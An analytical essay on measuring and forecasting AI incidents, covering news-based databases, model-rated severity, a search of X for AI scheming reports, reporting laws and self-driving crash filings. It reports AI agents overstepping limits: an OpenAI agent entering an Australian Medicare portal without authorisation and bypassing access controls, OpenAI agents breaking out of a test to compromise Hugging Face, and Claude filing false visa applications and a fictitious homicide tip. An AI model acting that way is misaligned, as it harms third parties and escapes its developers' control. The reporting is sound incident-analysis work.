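One kind of incident that public databases miss is harm with no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the effects on families continued long after the accusations, with some children going into foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and the database counts it as one.

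Repeated failures cause a similar problem. Reports on Tesla crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart, and some reports cover many crashes at once. One database entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A forecaster who counts entries would give it the same weight as an entry about a single damaged car.

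Some harms are visible only across a whole population. The database includes a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, so there is no obvious way to count incidents.

Databases can also assign an incident to the wrong period. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event or of the earliest known harm. If neither is known, editors use the date of a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article. A surge in lawsuits over old harms with unknown dates would therefore look like an increase in new incidents.

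The database records allegations without investigating them, and developers seldom confirm or correct the details. In 2023, its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to stay unknown even where reporting is mandatory, because companies may not log what a system did and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

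Counting the reports attached to each incident is a poor way to correct for press attention, because the counts depend on which articles volunteers chose to submit. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found 4,743 reports for 962 incidents, an average of about five per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to add reports that contribute new facts or perspectives and to avoid redundant copies. A crash that a hundred newspapers covered by reprinting one agency story could therefore have fewer reports attached than a minor dispute with a long court record.

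The OECD's monitor counts articles for each entry only over the first four days, so a story that stays in the news for months may appear as several entries, each with modest coverage.

### Errors in rating severity

A forecast of serious incidents also depends on who decides which ones are serious. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well this works. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents independently, then agreed on a consensus. The researchers compared eight language models with that consensus.

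The researchers measured agreement on scaled ratings with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before their discussion, the two experts' ratings had a kappa of only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Several models' severity ratings agreed with the consensus at least as well as the experts' initial ratings had agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models' ratings agreed with the consensus less than would be expected by chance.

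After the researchers clarified the instructions for the EU risk level, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five of the tracker's classifications.

This is weak evidence that the model rates incidents as well as an expert does. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they used to develop them, and for classifications with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the match rate by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because a consensus removes some of each expert's errors and so is easier to agree with than a single expert.

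When run three times on the same incident, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rating errors can distort a trend even if the error rates stay constant. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 20 are severe. A model correctly labels 80% of the severe ones and wrongly labels 5% of the others as severe. Its count is 16 + 49 = 65, more than three times the true number. If the number of severe incidents doubles to 40 while the total stays at 1,000, the model's count rises to 32 + 48 = 80, an increase of only 23%, because most of the incidents it labels severe are false positives.

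If the database had missed a constant share of incidents, its counts would still have shown the doubling. So for rare categories, false alarms can distort a growth forecast more than missed cases.

MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and instructions. This should make old and new ratings more comparable, but it will change past totals.

### Searching social media instead of news

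Many failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts) never become news, but users post about them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts reporting scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend, and related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

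The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model read the rest, including their screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same incident.

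| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these incidents. This is partly because news outlets favour human stories and measurable harm over technical mishaps, and partly because the definitions differ. The database requires harm or a near miss, while a post could score 5 for minor misbehaviour that hurt nobody.

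The count also depends on the scoring. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. To check the model's scores, two experts rated 52 posts. The experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.70, and the model's with their consensus was 0.77, which is good agreement. But the researchers picked those posts partly to include examples of each behaviour, and such posts may be easier to score than typical ones.

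Because so few posts qualify, even a low error rate could make many of the accepted posts false alarms. If the model wrongly accepted 0.2% of the 183,420 posts it scored, about 370 of the 895 accepted posts would be mistakes. Fake screenshots would add to that number. The researchers told the model to mark down implausible evidence and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they acknowledge that some reports may still be false.

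Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Two rough measures of attention rose less. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Growing discussion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. The OECD makes a similar comparison by reporting incidents as a share of all AI news.

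Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about 2.9-fold growth, but this does not measure how much more often AI systems misbehave. Companies released several new agents and models during those five months, so people probably used agents more. Users may also have learned to post clearer screenshots, which would raise the share of posts that score 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figures for total use and do not claim to measure misbehaviour per use.

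Searching X also replaces the biases of journalists with those of X's users, who are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. The method therefore finds many failures of coding tools and probably few in hospitals, schools or government offices. Employees may be unable to share what happened at work, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual happened. The biased hiring decision would be as hard to find on X as in the news, because the applicant has no transcript to post.

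These biases could change faster than those of the press. A change in who uses X, or in what the platform lets researchers collect, could alter the count within weeks. Forecasters should therefore keep incidents found this way in a separate series. At the February–March rate of about 300 a month, they would far outnumber those in the AI Incident Database, which added 109 from February through April 2026.

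## What must AI developers report to governments, and who sees it?

News-based databases miss failures that journalists never hear about. Developers may know about these failures, and a legal duty to report could bring them into the data. But forecasters will learn very little from the AI-specific duties that lawmakers have passed so far, because those duties cover only grave events and most filings stay confidential.

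### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models.

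| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (August 2026 as enacted; Commission proposed a delay) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | No public register | No |
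| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public register | No |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No |
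| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report | No |

None of the four duties collects usage data, so even a complete count would not give a rate of harm per use.

California requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the developer loses control of a model, the developer must report it only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only incident they must report without actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and only if this happens outside a test designed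 to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Counts of such rare events would show little about trends for years. If California's average rose from two reports a year to four, there would still be a 27% chance under the Poisson model that the first year at the higher average would bring no more reports than the year before. The state publishes one summary a year, so a forecaster would have only five data points by 2031.

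Large developers must also send California, normally every three months, summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could learn something from these about models the public has never seen. But the law exempts both these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so they won't help outside forecasters.

Article 73 may not have produced any reports yet. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (January 2026) expected the article's guidelines to take effect in August 2026. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it has little to apply to until the rules on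 which systems are high-risk take effect. Even on the original timetable, there would be only four months of reports by now, which is not enough to fit a trend to.

The Article 73 count will omit some deaths even after reporting starts. If an AI medical device kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical device rules. For such devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Anyone forecasting medical AI incidents would need the device reports as well.

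Fernández Ashman and her co-authors also object that the draft guidelines assume a single system causes each incident. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any explicit coordination. Perhaps no single company would recognise such harm as its own to report. The draft also gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident, whereas California's law requires a channel for the public.

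Adding the official series together could also count the same incident more than once. A single serious failure could lead to reports in California, New York and Brussels, all under different deadlines. If each authority publishes only an anonymous total, a forecaster can't remove the duplicates.

### The US federal position

US federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents, according to an account of the rules published on 16 September 2026 by CNA, the Singapore-based news service. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and some federal laws require the same in health and finance. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no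 investor or consumer was harmed.

Several bills would change this, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

The White House has meanwhile described reporting as an obligation but has not made it a legal one. In late September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards that President Trump called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

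After Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that month, the task force said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was mandatory. It called this a critical national security duty and said the government would not tolerate late reports. The statement specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report that draws on Axios.

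Clayton's remarks suggest that the legal duty does not yet exist. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October he cited the Anthropic case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days from its formation to make recommendations, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027. Forecasters should therefore not treat October 2026 as the start of a federal data series. The statement may still have made companies more willing to report, which would raise the number of voluntary reports.

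### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who learned of the breach and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the public announcement.

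| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
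| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* overstates the gap between the breach and the email by one day, because it counts from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. The gap was 83 days in either country's time.

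OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified anyone, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A law naming the recipient would probably have removed much of the delay inside the government.

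On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement, which lists activity at four public bodies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed and the agents seem to have downloaded only public material. HeadTopics describes three government websites. An editor could therefore count the same disclosure as one, three or four incidents, depending on how they treat related events and failed attempts.

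OpenAI's voluntary reports at first left out the Medicare breach. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning model actions it did not intend, along with six incident reports. By then its security team had known about the breach for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, while the six reports came from faster tracks. Anyone who used those first reports as a sample of OpenAI's incidents would have missed the kind that matters most to outsiders.

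### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk, which cites The New York Times. RMF24 reports that this and several other incidents were discovered in late September. Anthropic informed the agencies involved, briefed the White House and published a report in October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* notes that the report did not name most of the agencies.

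In another of the incidents, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to the police department's statement in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department published its own account and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

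Both companies found these incidents by reviewing old test records. They began the reviews after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. A chart by disclosure date would show a wave of incidents in September and October, but the incidents go back to at least May, and much of the wave reflects when the companies looked. Similar earlier incidents may never enter the data if the companies did not keep the records or did not look back far enough.

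### What the deadlines would have changed

The laws' deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or establishes that it happened. In the Australian case, 54 of the 83 days before notification (65%) passed before OpenAI documented the breach on 12 August. If the deadlines had run from that date, California's 15-day limit would have required notification by day 69, and New York's 72-hour limit by day 57. For the Philadelphia tip, the deadlines would not have started to run until day 72.

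Probably none of the four duties would have applied. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophe. California's remaining trigger requires that the model deceive OpenAI to escape the company's own controls. The Medicare agent worked around a website's restrictions, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that kind of deception. OpenAI was running an experimental internal model, not a high-risk system sold in the EU. Article 55 is harder to rule out because its wording is broad, but the EU's definition of a serious incident requires grave harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

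So two of the year's most prominent AI incidents would probably be missing from the official record even if companies filed every required report. If California's first summary showed zero reports, a forecaster could conclude only that no company had reported an event extreme enough to qualify, not that frontier models had behaved well in 2026.

### When a new duty begins

Australia may soon have a broader reporting duty. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises The Guardian, says the review recommended only that the government consider such a duty. The government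 expects to publish national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027, but it has not set a deadline for reports.

A duty to report all misaligned behaviour would produce far more reports than California's law, and counts from before and after it began would not be comparable. The invented figures below show a country where reportable events grow by 10% a year and a reporting duty begins in year 4. Companies need a year to set up their procedures, so the probability that an event is reported rises in two steps.

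| Year | Events that happened | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 11 |
| 3 | 121 | 10% | 12 |
| 4 (duty begins) | 133 | 40% | 53 |
| 5 | 146 | 60% | 88 |
| 6 | 161 | 60% | 97 |

Reports more than quadruple in year 4, although events rise by only a tenth. Year 5 is more likely to mislead forecasters, because a careful one might discard the data from before the law and measure growth from year 4 to year 5, which is about 65%. Extrapolating that rate gives about 145 reports for year 6, about 50% more than the actual 97. Growth in reports doesn't match growth in events until year 6, when compliance has settled.

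A standard way to handle such a break is to give the model a separate term for it:

**log(expected reports) = a + b × year + c × duty**

Here *duty* is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, *b* is the underlying growth and *c* is the size of the jump. If reporting rises at once from 10% to 60%, *c* is the logarithm of 6, and the model can recover the true trend. If reporting rises gradually, as in the table, the estimate of *b* mixes part of the improvement in compliance with the growth in harm. The estimate of *c* also includes the effect of anything else that changed when the law took effect, such as a new generation of agents released that month.

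A second series can help to separate them. If a news-based database kept its methods constant and grew by 10% while official reports quadrupled, better reporting would be the likelier explanation. The comparison weakens once journalists start writing stories from the official reports, because the law then raises both counts. It also works only for harms that both sources cover. (Rules for reporting vehicle crashes allow a comparison of this kind.)

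Reports from the first year of a new reporting duty may also include old incidents. If the law counts the deadline from the date of discovery, companies that search their records in response could report incidents from years earlier. An annual total without incident dates would make these all look new.

### Why governments keep the reports secret

Publishing a report too early can expose the system that an AI agent has just broken into. According to Search Engine Journal, most of the organisations in Anthropic's October report asked the company not to name them, to protect their systems. Australian officials had the same worry. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. His staff were still checking the logs to find out what the agent had done.

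Confidentiality may also encourage companies to make reports they would otherwise avoid. Protection from penalties, which Australia is expected to offer companies that report on time, may have the same effect. Early reports often contain guesses about the cause, and a company that expects those guesses to appear in the press has a reason to wait until it is certain. A prompt but incomplete private report is more useful to a government trying to contain an incident than a polished public one a month later.

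These arguments support delaying publication and removing names, but they don't justify withholding the count. Services Australia took the portal offline nine days before the public heard of the breach, so the announcement no longer put the portal at risk. Other flaws take longer to fix, and an authority could wait until each one is repaired before publishing the case. Forecasters don't need to know which agency an agent entered or how. They need the month of the event, the month of discovery, the type of harm and a measure of how much people used the system.

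Anonymity is hard to guarantee because there are so few frontier developers. If New York published a monthly table with one incident in it, journalists would call each company and might soon work out which one had reported it. Quarterly totals with broad categories would reduce that risk and still give forecasters four times as many data points as an annual summary.

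## How closely does a news-based database match mandatory crash reports?

Self-driving cars are the main exception to this secrecy, because researchers can compare news-based records with mandatory company reports. In California, monthly counts from the two sources are only weakly correlated. The design of the comparison explains part of the mismatch, but even on a generous reading, news-based counts are a poor guide to the number of collisions each month.

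Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They treat the filings as the closest available approximation to the truth. There were 793 filings and 75 database incidents, so the database included fewer than one in ten reported collisions, even if every entry was a Californian crash. It would still show the right trend if that share stayed steady, so its usefulness for tracking trends depends on whether the two counts rise and fall together.

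### The monthly comparison

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents per month in the database | 0 to 4 |
| Collisions per month in the filings | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 |
| Months with the same risk phase | 15.3% |
| Same-phase months expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.062 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation here is 0.123, so the filings account for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the database's counts (0.123² = 0.015).

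Abraham and colleagues compared the two series at 13 time offsets in case news coverage came late. The correlation was highest with the database two months behind the filings, which they consider consistent with media delay, though it was not statistically significant. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with 85 months of unrelated data, the highest of 13 independent correlations would average about 0.18. The database series also seems to count each incident in the month it happened, so slow coverage should not shift it.

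For the phase comparison, the researchers gave each month one of six labels based on its risk level and recent trend, such as "No Evidenced Occurrence" for months without incidents and "Rapid Expansion" for months with a rising trend. They labelled the two series separately, and the labels matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

Some matches would happen by chance. If the database spent 20% of months in a phase and the filings spent 30%, the two would coincide there in 6% of months (0.2 × 0.3) even if they were unrelated. Adding up these products for all the phases gives 9.7%. Cohen's κ is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

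**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely better than chance. This is unweighted kappa, which counts disagreements between similar phases as heavily as any others, unlike the weighted kappa in MIT's study of severity ratings. Weighting would probably not raise the result much, because the months that the database labels "Endemic Mitigated" are spread almost evenly over the filings' five phases.

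### How much agreement was possible?

The labels made high agreement impossible. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months (54%), so those months are labeled "No Evidenced Occurrence". The filings never receive that label, because Abraham and colleagues say California had at least one reported collision every month. That conflicts with the monthly range of 0 to 22 they also report. The two sources could therefore agree in at most 39 months, and even agreement in all 39 would have given a κ of only 0.40.

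In those 39 months, the labels matched 13 times (33%), compared with about 8 times (21%) expected by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.15. This calculation assumes that the filings had the same mix of phases in those months as in the whole period. The empty months account for part of the low score, but agreement is still weak without them.

Small counts also limit the correlation. Suppose the database picked up a random share *p* of the filed collisions, with no bias towards dramatic ones. If monthly filings have mean *m* and variance *V*, the expected correlation *r* satisfies

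**r² = pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)**

The filings average roughly 10 a month. The database had 39 incidents in the four years with mileage data, or about 0.8 a month, so *p*, the share of filings it captures, would be around 8%. The paper doesn't give the variance, but if the standard deviation is 5, the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only 0.42. Even an unbiased database this small would therefore look unreliable from month to month.

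The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below 0.42. With 85 months of data, its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so sampling error probably does not explain the whole gap. Either the share of collisions that reach the database varies over time, or the two sources cover different events.

### Different places and different events

The two sources cover different events. The filings include only collisions in California, while the database includes incidents from anywhere. The database also includes Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to supervise the car, which Abraham and colleagues do not count as autonomous.

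The researchers rated only three of the 75 incidents as "substantial", and two of those are not crashes. One concerns the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and the other concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The third is a collision in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, but the paper's severity analysis dates it to January 2023 instead of October.

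The two sources also differ in the severity of the crashes they cover, because a company must file a report on a scraped bumper that no newspaper would mention. If most filings are for minor scrapes, the database could track serious crashes quite well and still have a low correlation with total filings. Comparing only driverless collisions in California, separately for crashes with and without injuries, would show how much of the mismatch comes from news coverage. Matching individual crashes across the two sources would be better still, because it would measure the reporting probability directly.

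The stated period is also wrong, because January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85. A separate analysis of Cruise's filings puts the company's October 2023 suspension at position 57 in the series, which fits a start in January 2019 if the count begins at zero. An 85-month series starting then would end in January 2026, 11 months after the database series stops.

If the researchers filled those 11 months with zeros, they added 11 months in which the sources could not match. Excluding those months would lower the share of empty months from 54% to 47% and raise agreement from 15.3% to 17.6%. The database would still be a poor measure of collisions, but the published κ would need to be recalculated.

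### When did the number of crashes change?

Abraham and colleagues also used an algorithm to find change points, dates when the average level of a series shifts. The table compares these dates with the changes they found by reading the database entries.

| Date | Filings, algorithm | Database, algorithm | Database, expert reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | | |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes | |
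| December 2021 | Yes | | |
| June 2022 | | | Yes |
| October 2022 | | Yes | |
| August 2023 | Yes | | |
| October 2023 | | | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes | |

The algorithm found change points in February 2021 and November 2024 in both sources. All six of its dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that it considered only every fifth month, a common way to save computing time. With so few possible dates, three random change points in one series and five in the other would share at least two dates about a quarter of the time. Two exact matches are therefore less surprising than they would be if any month were possible.

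The five-month steps may also explain why the filings seem to change in August 2023, two months before Cruise stopped driving. August is the closest date to October that the algorithm could have chosen.

Cruise's suspension shows why the difference between the sources matters to a forecaster. The company's filings fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, while average incident levels in the database, which cover the whole industry, were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was far from statistically significant, but a forecaster looking only at the database series would have seen no sign that a large fleet had left the road.

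### Can experts see what the algorithm missed?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone are not enough and that people who know the industry can learn more from the same entries. They set aside the Tesla incidents and focused on California, because the few incidents elsewhere came from small test deployments. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on miles driven. They then looked for entries that showed a company starting or stopping operations.

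This reading produced three dates: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. The 2016 date is too early to check against the filings. Abraham and colleagues write that the reading identified two of the changes in the filings that matter most for policy, presumably those of December 2021 and August 2023. Cruise's withdrawal matches well, but June 2022 is six months after the nearest change in the filings.

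The expert reading therefore found at most two of the filings' five change points, the same number as the algorithm. The two methods found different ones, so using both might work better than using either alone.

The paper's two versions make different claims about expert judgement. In the preprint's abstract, Abraham and colleagues write that an informed panel can combine its knowledge with incident data and statistical tools to reach useful judgements. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they claim that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". Both versions report a κ of 0.062.

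The stronger claim needs a stronger test, because the readers were the researchers themselves. They deliberately avoided using companies' safety reports and mileage, but they could not forget what they already knew about Cruise. Its collapse was national news. The company suspended driverless operations across the country, lost its California permit and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). Someone who knows this will recognise the October 2023 entry as a turning point, whether or not anything in the database indicates it.

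In a fair test, experts would commit to dates for the turning points before seeing the filings, in an area whose history they did not know. The researchers would also count false alarms, since an expert who names enough turning points will get some right by chance. Forecasters have a harder task because they must recognise a turning point before anyone knows the outcome.

### What the mileage figures add

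Companies' test cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The database contained 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles.

The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by an estimated 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. Over four years, the estimated decline would be a large improvement of about 1.1 incidents per million miles.

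However, a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274). The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles over the four years to a rise of about 0.9.

The estimate is so uncertain because the monthly numbers are small. Companies drove about 490,000 miles in an average month, so a single incident raised that month's rate by about 2 per million miles. That is more than the four-year average, so one extra news story could make a safe month look dangerous.

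The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded in other states, incidents would rise even if the recorded mileage didn't. Abraham and colleagues note this problem when comparing their figure with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The comparison also depends on the source of the crash count. About 10 filed collisions and 490,000 miles a month would give a rate of around 20 per million miles, 12 times the news-based figure. Many of those collisions may be too minor for a human driver to report to the police, so neither figure is enough to determine whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

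The filings contain about ten times as many events as the database, so combining them with the mileage could give a much more precise trend. That trend would be more useful to forecasters than the news-based rate.

### The federal crash-reporting order

National data would remove some of the geographical mismatch. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required named companies to report crashes under a standing order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

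NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025:

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | No report |

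Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Most of the data are public, unlike the reports under the AI-specific laws.

The 2025 changes lower the number of reports even if the roads stay equally dangerous. Minor damage often no longer counts when another vehicle hits the automated car. Companies involved in the same crash also no longer need to file separate reports unless they have different information. Suppose there are 100 crashes a month, and under the old rules 15 of them produced a second report, for a total of 115. If the new rules exempt 20 minor crashes and remove the duplicates, the total falls to 80. A forecaster who counted reports would see a 30% improvement in safety that never happened. (A known rule change can also help to test for withholding.)

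Counting only the most serious crashes should reduce the problem, because the new damage threshold does not affect them. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, so forecasters can remove most duplicates. The identifier can be missing or wrong if a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number. Splitting the totals by type of system is riskier, because companies sometimes confused automated driving systems with Level 2 systems in older reports.

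The current rules may not last either. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA said it would keep the crash-reporting order unchanged for now but planned to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected a proposal to collect near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also described the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not currently designed to produce comparable rates.

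The data are better suited to that purpose than to forecasting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles drive, so the federal data alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. An automated car typically has many sensors and can send detailed data to its operator. Level 2 cars usually belong to private owners. Their manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn whether the system was engaged. If two manufacturers each had 100 reportable crashes, but one learned of 95 and the other of 40, the first would look more than twice as dangerous. Both could have complied fully, because the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of a crash. A manufacturer that upgrades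 its cars' data connection will probably report more crashes the following year, even if its software has improved.

### What Cruise left out

A crash report filed on time can still omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise filed reports one day and ten days later, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. The company disclosed it in an updated report the following month.

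NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for better reporting. It also amended four reports on other crashes. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

This crash was in the data from the start, so a forecast of the number of crashes would have been unaffected, but a forecast of crash severity, or of how often cars make things worse after an impact, would have relied on a false description. The case concerns federal reports and does not show that Cruise's California filings were wrong. It is still a reason to treat mandatory reports as good evidence that a collision happened but weaker evidence of what the car did.

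As part of the penalty, the settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, the number of vehicles in operation and whether they had drivers. NHTSA's general order does not collect this exposure data from any company.

### Tesla's late reports

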